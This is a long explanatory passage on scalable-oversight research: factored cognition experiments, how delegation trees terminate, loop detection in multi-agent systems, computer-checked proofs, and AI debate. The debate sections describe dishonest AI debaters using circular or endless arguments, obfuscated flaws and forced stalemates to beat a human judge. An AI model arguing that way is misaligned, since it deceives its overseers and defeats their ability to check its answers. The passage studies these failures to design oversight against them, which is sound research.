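Reading comprehension was harder. Over two months, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session, they answered questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer it or write subquestions for others.

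A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and said the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

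Every question came with a budget of time to use or pass on to subquestions, so no chain could continue forever. The participants didn't agree on how to use their budgets, and some norms were still unsettled at the end, such as whether to return time they couldn't use well. Ought also found that 90-second turns made people frantic, and planned to limit the amount of text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out. A text limit keeps each contribution small, but without a separate budget it doesn't limit the number of contributions.

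The unfinished questions are therefore hard to interpret. Some trees may have needed only another hour. In others, participants may have been writing new questions as fast as they answered old ones.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a more loosely structured experiment from late 2018. Volunteer programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone new. They didn't have to write subquestions and could continue where the last person had stopped.

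In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Three people solved one of these, Prize Strings, each building on the previous person's work. Another attempt came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 turns. The longest chain had 41 people and failed. One wrong line of code remained at the end, and no one found it in ten minutes.

One participant recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that in a few cases reading took up the whole turn. The turns that went well began with a small task that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

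Wentworth presented this experiment as an utter failure of factored cognition. A participant had told him that progress rarely accumulated, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. That may have happened, but it doesn't match what happened with Prize Strings. The total of four solutions is also weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the 40 problems received an average of about 70 minutes each. Many chains stopped before using as much time as one programmer might need.

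Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and noted that they had not compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. Shah had predicted poor results before anyone played. He guessed that one puzzle would take more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 people. He would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.

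Each person in the relay also received the same puzzle rather than a smaller one, so the chain made progress only if the notes and code improved. When they didn't, the next person started where the previous one had, but with more to read.

### Checking arguments about film reviews

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the organisation's aim as delegating open-ended work to experts who care only about a clear feedback signal, so somebody has to judge their work. By then, Ought had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of the experts' work, which brought its experiments closer to the weak hypothesis.

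*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

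Each judge saw one step but not the review. Depending on the step, they estimated how likely it was that the subclaims supported the main claim or that the quotations supported a subclaim. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. These settings used almost the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be above 23%, but Ought chose them after seeing the data. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75%, the method accepted a quarter of the true claims, and 40% of the claims it accepted were false.

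The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Many of their mistakes involved something missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the step, but the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review says what the reviewer was not glad about.

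True claims failed for a related reason. A critic may praise a film over a whole paragraph without praising it in any single sentence, so a 200-character quotation can't convey the praise. In Harth's terms, the paragraph has no short result to pass up the tree.

Ought concluded that judges who see single steps can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was still brittle. It hoped that larger trees with simpler steps would help. The experiment gave limited support for this, because the results did not show whether arguments with subclaims did better than those that went straight from quotations to the main claim. Ought employees also wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited a tree of this size.

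The design is more relevant to endless splitting than the scores are. Experts who had read the whole review built the trees, and no tree had more than two levels, so every tree was finished before a judge saw it. The judges checked steps but never had to decide whether a question needed splitting again.

Failure in these experiments would not show that splitting questions is hopeless. Shah didn't expect a small group without extra tools to solve hard textbook exercises, and he believed Ought didn't either. He thought Ought had picked tasks where success would be valuable, even though failure would not be decisive.

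### How often must a subquestion be easy?

An experiment on termination could count how many subquestions people answer directly and how many they split again. A small difference in these counts can matter a lot, as a simple model with invented figures illustrates.

Suppose every question Hugh splits has three subquestions, and each subquestion needs further splitting with probability p and is otherwise a base case. Each split then leads directly to 3p more splits on average. If N is the average number of questions that somebody splits, counting the first, then N = 1 + 3pN. At p = 0.3, N = 10. Including base cases, these trees contain 31 questions on average, and they always end.

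At p = 0.4, each split leads to 1.2 more on average. Some trees still end by luck. Let e be the probability that a tree ends. Each of the three subquestions must either be a base case, with probability 0.6, or need splitting and have a tree that ends, with probability 0.4e. So

e = (0.6 + 0.4e)³.

This equation's two solutions between 0 and 1 are about 0.56 and 1. The smaller one is correct because the chance that a tree ends within a given number of levels starts at zero and rises with each extra level, but never exceeds the smaller solution. The tree therefore goes on forever with probability about 0.44.

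| Chance that a subquestion needs splitting | Average number of questions split | Chance that the tree never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.40 | infinite | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | infinite | 0.76 |

The model assumes that every subquestion has the same chance of needing another split, regardless of its depth in the tree or whether other subquestions split. Under strict decomposition, the chance instead falls with depth. Suppose it is 0.9 for the first subquestions, 0.8 for their own subquestions, and so on down to zero. The early chances are far worse than in any row of the table, but every tree ends, after about 200 splits on average.

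The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because hard questions tend to lead to hard subquestions. Suppose half of all topics have p = 0.1 at every level and the other half have p = 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at the first level of each tree would find that 30% of subquestions needed splitting, as in the first row of the table, but about 38% of the trees would never end.

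## How do working AI systems keep delegation from looping?

A developer who can't tell whether a tree of questions will end can still limit how far it grows. When an AI agent delegates, ordinary software carries its request to another copy of the model. That software can count requests, compare their wording and block them. It applies its rules every time, whereas Hugh might forget one when he is tired.

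### Budgets and other limits

In Ought's budget scheme, each sub-call has a limit on how much budget it can use. When it returns, the software deducts only the amount it used from the asker's budget. If every call uses one unit, a budget of 100 units allows at most 100 calls.

A budget that shrinks at each step makes delegation strict even when the questions loop. Asking "Which week should we travel?" with 40 units left is a different request from asking it with 12 units left, and the second request ranks below the first. The loop ends, but only after it uses up its whole budget, and the same question may get different answers in different parts of the tree.

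Dividing a budget well is also hard. Suppose Hugh has 1,000 units and everyone shares theirs equally among ten subquestions. The first level gets about 100 units each, the second about 10, and the third less than one. An easy branch may return most of its units after a hard branch has already run out. Ought suggests starting with a small portion and increasing it later. If each new attempt has twice the budget of the last, all the failed attempts together use less than the successful one, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 16. If a question loops, though, doubling only makes each failed attempt use more, so somebody still has to set a final limit.

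In the comments on paulfchristiano's HCH post, Vaniver suggested passing along a number that shows how subdivided a question has become. Software can use such a number to cap the depth of the tree, but the total work still multiplies with each level.

A fixed cap on depth also limits which problems the system can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers models that can hold only a polynomial amount of text at a time. They reach EXP, the class in Hubinger's second proof, with deep recursion, but at constant depth they can do no more than a single model that manages its own notes, for example by summarising them.

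Developers can also require each subquestion to be smaller than its parent. The asker declares the subquestion's size, and the software rejects it if it isn't smaller. This works well if the software can calculate the size itself, as it can with the number of pages left to read. If a model instead labels its own questions "difficulty 7", "difficulty 6" and so on, it can reword the same question and give it a lower number each time. The chain will still end, but the measure then only limits its depth.

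### Recognising a question that comes back

Vaniver's record of earlier questions lets software block a repeat before the budget runs out, but the record takes up more space with each question. If each question is 50 words long, the hundredth in a chain comes with almost 5,000 words of history, and the chain passes on about 250,000 words in total.

Software can shorten the record by storing a brief code calculated from each question's text, but then it recognises only exact copies. It would miss "When are we going?" if the record contained "Which week should we travel?" A language model can compare meanings instead, but it will sometimes miss a paraphrase or treat two different questions as the same. In the strict method of adding, it might mistake "What is 2 + 4?" for a repeat of "What is 2 + 5?" and block a sound decomposition. If it misses a paraphrase, the loop continues until the budget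 stops it, so a record works best alongside a budget.

A shared table of answers can help too. Ought suggests saving every response in the table and checking it before asking anyone. The software can mark a question "in progress" when someone starts on it. If the same question then arrives from further down the same chain, the chain has looped. If it arrives from a separate branch, the asker can usually wait for the answer.

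Agents can also create a loop by waiting for each other. Suppose one agent is working on the week and waiting for the place, while another is working on the place and waiting for the week. Neither has repeated a question, so checking each agent's record separately won't reveal the loop. The software has to track which agents are waiting for which and look for a cycle.

Storing answers saves work but also spreads mistakes, because every branch that asks the same question gets the same wrong reply. If a copy gives up after ten calls and the table of stored answers records only "no answer", a later copy allowed a thousand calls will give up immediately. The table should also record how many calls the first copy made and why it stopped.

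### Why unresolved questions should stay unresolved

When software finds a loop, it has to send something back to the copy that asked. Suppose a coding agent checks whether a software package is safe to install by asking the security team's agent whether the team has approved it, and that agent approves whatever the coding agent considers safe. If the software breaks the loop by guessing "yes", both agents will report "yes" and the log will show two approvals, even though both would have reported "no" if the software had guessed "no".

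The questions in the loop can't justify each other's answers if every entry starts at "unresolved", like the "?" in the rounds of amplification, and agents fill in an answer only from answers already in the table. The first question in the loop to get an answer would need the answer to another question in the loop, which would still be unresolved. So all of them stay unresolved.

This procedure produces the least fixed point, which contains only the answers that follow from the rules when starting with no answers. It therefore excludes a universal answer that persists only because it is copied.

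The agents' rules must also treat "unresolved" as missing information. Suppose the security team's policy is to approve a package unless someone reports a problem. If its agent asks whether there is a problem, gets "unresolved" back, and approves the package, it is guessing that there is no problem.

The least fixed point also omits some good answers, such as "Bali in May" and "Alaska in July", because the choices of place and week depend on each other.

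A copy that gets the reply "no progress" may rephrase its question and try again, so failed attempts have to count against the budget. It helps if the reply includes a reason. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, describes a decision-making unit that either acts or reports why it stopped. The reason may be a conflict it couldn't reconcile, a feature of the situation it couldn't represent, or a halt required by its values. The paper proves that the unit always finishes in a finite number of steps, but the work is theoretical. The paper also describes Soar, an older cognitive architecture that identifies the kind of impasse it has reached and creates a subgoal to resolve it. A system can get stuck on these subgoals too, so they also need a limit.

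### Tasks that shrink by construction

Some developers prevent loops by choosing a way of splitting that always makes the task smaller. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, until only one was left. This made supervision easier because a person could judge one summary without reading the whole book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as an average human-written one.

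Suppose the book has 100,000 words and the model turns each 2,000-word section into 200 words. The first pass leaves 10,000 words, the second leaves 1,000, and the third produces the final summary. The process would still end if each summary were only one word shorter than its source, but it could take thousands of passes. If the model returned as many words as it received, the process would never end. Software can enforce a limit on the length of each summary by counting words, without judging the summary's quality.

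*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar program for summarising a large codebase. The base case is a length check. If the text fits into one call, the model answers directly. Otherwise, the program cuts the text into chunks about half the maximum size and calls itself on each. The step that joins the replies also needs a length check, because many short replies can add up to more text than one call can hold.

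*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed decomposition for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose one move and passed the new position to the next call, so the number of moves left fell by one each time.

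Even one mistake per million moves would probably have spoiled the result. The experimenters discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and took repeated samples at each step until one answer led the others by k votes. If each sample is independently right with probability p, and the wrong ones all agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

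With p = 99% and k = 3, about one vote in 970,000 goes wrong, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to about 99%. A little extra voting can therefore make a very long chain reliable, but only if the model is right more often than wrong at every step. If it usually makes the same mistake in some position, voting makes that mistake almost certain.

The experimenters also gave the model a rule for choosing each move. Their success is strong evidence that models can carry out a strict decomposition, but the model didn't have to find one.

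### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians now have much larger examples of strict decomposition in proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step and how the pieces fit together. Each proof can use only results that Lean has already accepted. If the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A, neither can come first, so Lean rejects the pair.

Lean also checks that recursive definitions end. It accepts the function f from earlier, which computes f(n) from f(n − 1), because n decreases to zero. It rejects g, which computes g(n) from g(n + 1). Lean requires a proof that some measure, here n, shrinks with each recursive call, so a model can't pass the check just by attaching a smaller number to the call.

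In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for shared work on proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

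Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones. The platform recorded the links between statements in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no path leads back to its start. Other agents could then ask which unproved statements were ready to work on. Lean would have rejected a circular proof anyway, but perhaps only after agents had spent days on its parts. The graph helped them avoid that waste while most statements were still unproved.

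Another problem is that agents can split a false statement again and again without ever finding a proof. In excerpts from Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic also published, an agent checked a statement it was relying on, a list of the rational points on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. It tested the two listed points in the equation (at (5, 9), both sides equal 90) and cited a published classification before accepting that the list was complete.

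*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers were given 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones. They also had the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the first project. The lead had instructions to split up and assign the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and a grader checked submitted proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (units of text about the length of a short word) as the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

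So the special platform wasn't essential for a stronger model with a good plan and some proved lemmas. The database still gave the agents a shared record of which agent was doing what, which the early attempts seem to have lacked. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

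Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's plan of the proof puts the final theorem at the centre of a wheel, with milestones and smaller theorems in rings around it by depth.

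Axiom's staff imposed only part of the hierarchy for another project, the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. Mehta says in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents found their own tasks and identified work they could do in parallel. Lean makes this freedom much safer, because an agent can choose a poor task without getting a false result accepted.

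Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so an agent could give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. That was possible because mathematicians had already stated the theorem precisely, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

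The checker can also contain errors. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that agents will find a proof. It would have rejected bad work from Anthropic's failed early attempts, but the agents would still have had to work out what to try next.

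Both large projects started from proofs that people had already found. Translating them was still hard, and Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, as well as many minor errors. But the published proofs gave the agents a route from the final theorem to simpler results, a route that nobody has for most questions about policy or safety.

### When models choose how to delegate

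Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models more freedom to choose how to split a task. A recursive language model keeps a long document outside the text it reads directly. It first sees only a few facts about the document, such as its length, then writes code that opens parts of the document and can call the model on them. It ends the run by storing a final answer.

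The experimenters capped the depth of these calls. At depth 0, the model could write code but not call another model. At depth 1, it could call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3, the models it called could make further calls. The table shows simple averages over four tasks and scores on the OOLONG-Pairs task, which requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5, average | Qwen3-Coder, average |
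|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 56.5 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 70.0 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 41.5 |

GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, so both the code and the extra levels helped a lot. Most of the average gain came from the first level of calls. Qwen3-Coder's average score fell slightly as depth increased, although it improved greatly on one task, a search through 1,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's frequent coding errors, which spread when the calls below it could also write code.

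The depth cap doesn't limit the number of calls at each level, because one line of code can start thousands. The typical run with GPT-5 cost less than giving the model the whole text, but the average cost was higher because the model had trouble finding an answer in a few runs. On one task at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang and colleagues leave "exploding sub-call costs" for future work. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) likewise treats the problems of what to keep and when to stop as most acute when language models call each other recursively.

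Hints about how to split a problem made a large difference. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of long reasoning problems alone, 50.6% when it could delegate, and 65.6% when it could delegate and also received hints. On the mathematics problems, delegation without hints reduced its success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, while delegation with hints raised it to 32.0%. With the hints, the model could reliably draw up a graph of the problem and solve it piece by piece. These results suggest that finding a good way to split a problem was often harder for the model than following one.

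*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) provides the best-known measurements of how teams of agents fail. It classifies their failures using more than 1,600 records of agents at work. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, according to the summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Repeated steps were the most common problem, at 15.7% of recorded failures, and 12.4% involved agents that didn't recognise when to stop. The agents mostly used models from the time of GPT-4o, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

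Another 6.2% of the failures involved stopping too early. A time limit would reduce the number of runs that go on too long, but it could easily cause more early stops. In the second Fermat run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue. This was reasonable because a grader decided which statements the team had proved. A recursive language model determines when to store its own final answer, and the software returns that answer whether or not the work supports it. Such a system needs to report whether it finished, ran out of budget or found a loop, because otherwise all three can look like an ordinary answer.

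Repeated steps also don't always signal trouble. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same classification for agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so software that ended every run at the first repetition would have stopped most of the successful ones. A programmer who runs the same test after changing the code is making progress, so a loop detector has to compare the information the agent has and the changes it has made, as well as its actions.

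## Do debate and market making avoid circular and endless arguments?

Software can catch a loop only if someone has specified what to look for. Debate and market making instead rely on an opponent to catch loops. In debate, two models defend different answers and a person picks the winner. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, while another tries to change that prediction. In both methods, the models find the subquestions, and the person only has to follow individual steps. But a model that is good at finding sound arguments may also be good at finding circular ones, so the rules have to ensure that they don't reward circular arguments.

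### How a debate narrows

In the original version of debate, by Irving and colleagues, two models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. After training, developers can ask for an opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

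Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that a faster service takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead changed her answer to Hawaii, she should lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska. Neither debater lists every fact about beaches and fares. The debate follows one path through the possible arguments, and the judge treats that path as evidence about the rest. This is reasonable only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

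OpenAI researchers tried debates between people in 2019, using physics puzzles that the judges found confusing. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of an argument.

They therefore introduced rules that force the debate to narrow. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims and objects to the opponent's claims. The opponent can accept or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

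Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine: five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. In the next round, the dishonest debater divides the five into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects to the second count, and the judge now has only five numbers to check.

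### Why a short debate can settle a huge question

This method also works for much larger ranges. To count the primes among 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks that half. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

Debate reaches PSPACE by repeatedly halving a computer's run, as Hugh did in amplification. For a run of 2¹¹⁰ steps, Alice states the final snapshot and the one halfway through. If the final snapshot is wrong, Bob says which half of the run contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 110 rounds they disagree about a single step, so the judge computes that step. The corresponding amplification tree has more than 2¹¹⁰ copies of Hugh, but the judge sees only one path through it.

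Irving and colleagues prove the general result by treating a question as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns making statements to a judge. Every PSPACE question is equivalent to asking whether Alice, who goes first, can choose her statements so that the judge finally says yes, whatever Bob replies. The number of turns and the judge's working time are both polynomial. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. Like amplification trees of polynomial depth, debates of this kind can't answer questions outside PSPACE.

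Perfect play is a strong assumption because it requires Bob to know which half of the run is wrong. A dishonest Alice can keep him from knowing by using an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can feasibly locate.

The debates about primes and snapshots end because each round halves the range or the run. Most topics have no quantity that shrinks like this, so a debater may be able to deliberately keep the debate from ending.

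### When an honest debater must win

In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah proved that an honest first player wins under three conditions:

- The right answer has a finite tree of subquestions that the judge could check step by step, as in the weak factored cognition hypothesis.
- The debate can last as long as necessary.
- The opponent has to dispute one of the honest player's subclaims or concede.

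The honest player states the answer, together with the answers to its subquestions. If the opponent disputes one of those answers, that subquestion becomes the new question, and the honest player answers it in the same way. Each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree of subquestions. Since the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches a claim that the judge can verify directly, and the honest player wins. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, because a player who always wins can't do better by changing strategy.

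Real debates have a limited number of rounds. If the tree has twelve levels below the original question and the debate has ten rounds, the last dispute may be about a claim that is still two levels above anything the judge can check. The judge then has to guess, even though the honest player has made no mistake, and the guess affects the result in the same way as the starting model M₀ does when amplification stops early. Shah noted that, with a limit, his proof would need every question to have a tree that fits within it, and he presumed that some questions don't.

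Barnes replied that this problem is narrower than it looks. If any answer has a tree that fits within the limit, it beats the answers that have only deeper trees. The problem arises when the debaters know something but have no argument for it that is both short enough and understandable to people. She wrote that the debaters then have no incentive to be honest.

Christiano suggested in 2020 that when a debate runs out of time, the judge should make a best guess. With N rounds left and no challenges, the judge would assume that each debater could defend all of their statements in an N-round debate. But two conflicting answers may both be defensible for N rounds. He called what to infer in that case "basically the open research question", and hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as N grew.

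### A proof that two and two make five

Circular arguments are easier to catch in debate than in HCH because the judge sees the whole path of the argument, while a copy of Hugh sees only his own question. If Alice supports a claim with something that depends on the same claim, Bob can point to both places in the transcript.

This works only if the circle is short enough to appear in the transcript. Shah hoped that a longer circle would lead to a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest side. He also hoped that most important questions need only short debates, and that an honest debater could win by saying early on that the time available wouldn't settle the matter. He said he was pretty unsure about all this.

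Demski was more worried about arguments that never repeat, and gave an example in which two players debate 2 + 2. Player 1 says 4, and supports it with 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Player 2 says 5, arguing that 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. Player 2 then defends 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, by claiming that 2 + 4 is 7, and can go on like this forever.

Every inference here is correct. If 2 + 4 were 7, then 2 + 3 would be 6. All the totals are one too high, but no step introduces the error, because each step takes it from the total of a larger sum. The function g from earlier, which computes g(n) from g(n + 1), has the same structure. A judge who can't add large numbers has no step to object to.

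Shah's proof doesn't cover this case because Player 2 never disputes any of Player 1's subclaims. He offers a rival argument, and the debate follows that instead. Shah preferred rules that make each side respond to the other's argument. Demski pointed out that under the rules Shah had in mind, a dishonest player could still choose to continue with an objection to his own argument. Shah responded by proposing to explore both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. Player 1's tree would then end in sums that the judge can do, while Player 2's would still be unfinished.

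Player 1 could also ask how many levels the rival argument has. Demski replied that in a debate of limited length, Player 2 can name a large number. If Player 2 says a million and the debate lasts 40 rounds, 999,960 levels remain at the end.

Player 1 can narrow the dispute by demanding the claim 500,000 levels down, choosing a half to dispute, and repeating this with each remaining half. After about 20 rounds, they reach either a single step or the final claim, which Player 2 has promised the judge can check. Player 2 can't keep that promise, because a chain of correct inferences that starts from a false total never reaches a true one. The judge would also have to penalise a player who refuses to give a length. That rule could be unfair to an honest player, who may know the right answer without knowing how long a full argument for it would be.

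Another remedy is cross-examination, which the OpenAI team introduced to deal with ambiguous claims. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of where the debate went next, so it can't change its answers to fit. Barnes suggested that each debater could in effect commit to a whole tree of claims, and the opponent could then point to the weakest claim or to a branch that never ends. For very large trees, this again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

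Demski thinks endless arguments also weaken one of the main reasons to trust debate. If HCH can compute an answer, a debater can use the HCH tree as an argument, so any trust in HCH carries over to debate. But if a debater can also win, or even just draw, with an endless tree, then success in debate no longer shows that HCH can compute the answer.

### Charging debaters to continue

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes looping as a practical problem. If a coin toss decides which debater chooses the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever he wins the toss, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands.

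The proposed remedy is to deduct points from the debater who chooses the next topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater loses these points and chooses the next topic. If both are, a random draw decides between them.

The judge also has to be sceptical. Barnes explained that by default the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it, so a debater can't win by making a claim and falling silent. The result depends on what each side can support and who has the burden of proof.

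| Honest debater's support | Dishonest debater's support | Who pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument that ends | Circular | The honest debater, until the judge can check a claim | The honest debater wins |
| None that ends | Circular | The dishonest debater, without ever reaching such a claim | The dishonest debater loses |
| None that ends | Circular | Neither | The judge sees two answers and trusts neither |

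Barnes thought endless trees should behave the same way as circles. An answer supported only by an endless tree would lose to an answer supported by a finite tree, and draw with an answer that has no support.

The size of the payment limits how deep an argument is worth making. Suppose winning is worth 20 points more than a stalemate and each extra round requires a payment of one point. An honest debater gains by arguing through a tree of 19 levels but not one of 30, even though both trees are finite. A smaller payment makes deeper arguments worthwhile, but it also reduces the penalty for looping.

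Payments don't stop a debater who is determined to loop. Suppose the honest debater needs to go down five levels, both sides always offer to pay, and each return to the old question undoes all the progress. The honest debater must then win five random draws in a row, which takes 62 rounds on average, and each side pays for about half of them. The rule works only if training produces debaters who would rather give up than keep losing points.

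The case in the last row of the table is the hardest for an overseer. In the tram line example from the discussion of city planning, one debater says the line will pay for itself because many people will live near it, and they will live there because of the line. The other says it will lose money because few people will live near it, and few will live there because a loss-making line won't last. Each answer supports itself, and neither debater can gain by paying to explore it further. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, but that doesn't help a judge who can't tell which one.

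A stalemate keeps the judge from accepting a circular argument, but it does not reward the model for telling the truth, and a debater who expects to lose will try to force a stalemate. Barnes and colleagues listed forced draws among their concerns for this reason.

### Arguments that defeat other arguments

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski looked for a justification of debate that doesn't depend on trees of subquestions. He began with an assumption from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome would violate a person's values, somebody could explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. A model trained to produce defeaters might also produce misleading ones, so he also assumed that every bad argument has a defeater.

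He then proposed a game in which one side makes a proposal and the two sides take turns replying. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody will answer it. If the statement seems to defeat the previous one, its author gains one point and the other side loses two. A player can concede at any time, and the debate may stop at random.

In his example, a person has found $100, and the first model suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person's next flat may not allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The scores are now −2 and +1. The first model replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. That brings both scores to −1, and the second model concedes.

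The unequal points are there to stop players from arguing after they have lost. Suppose a player can give a dishonest reply that earns one point, and that the opponent will refute it unless the debate stops first. If the chance of stopping is p and a refutation costs L points, the reply is worth on average

1 − L(1 − p).

With a 10% chance of stopping, this is +0.1 when L = 1 and −0.8 when L = 2. A one-point penalty therefore encourages a beaten player to keep lying in the hope of having the last word, while a two-point penalty makes conceding better.

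Shah noticed that the larger penalty also discourages honest replies. Suppose the first player lies and the second knows a true refutation, but the first could defeat it with another convincing lie 60% of the time. Ignoring the chance of stopping, the refutation would score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the second player does better to say nothing, which leaves the lie unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". He later added a note to the post conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring.

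Shah's broader objection applies to any scoring rule. Suppose every statement, true or false, has a defeater that would convince the judge. The players see only which statements defeat which others, and this doesn't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Then for any honest strategy, there is a sometimes dishonest one that scores just as well, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Either the first player makes a statement and the second concedes, or they continue until one of them happens to speak last.

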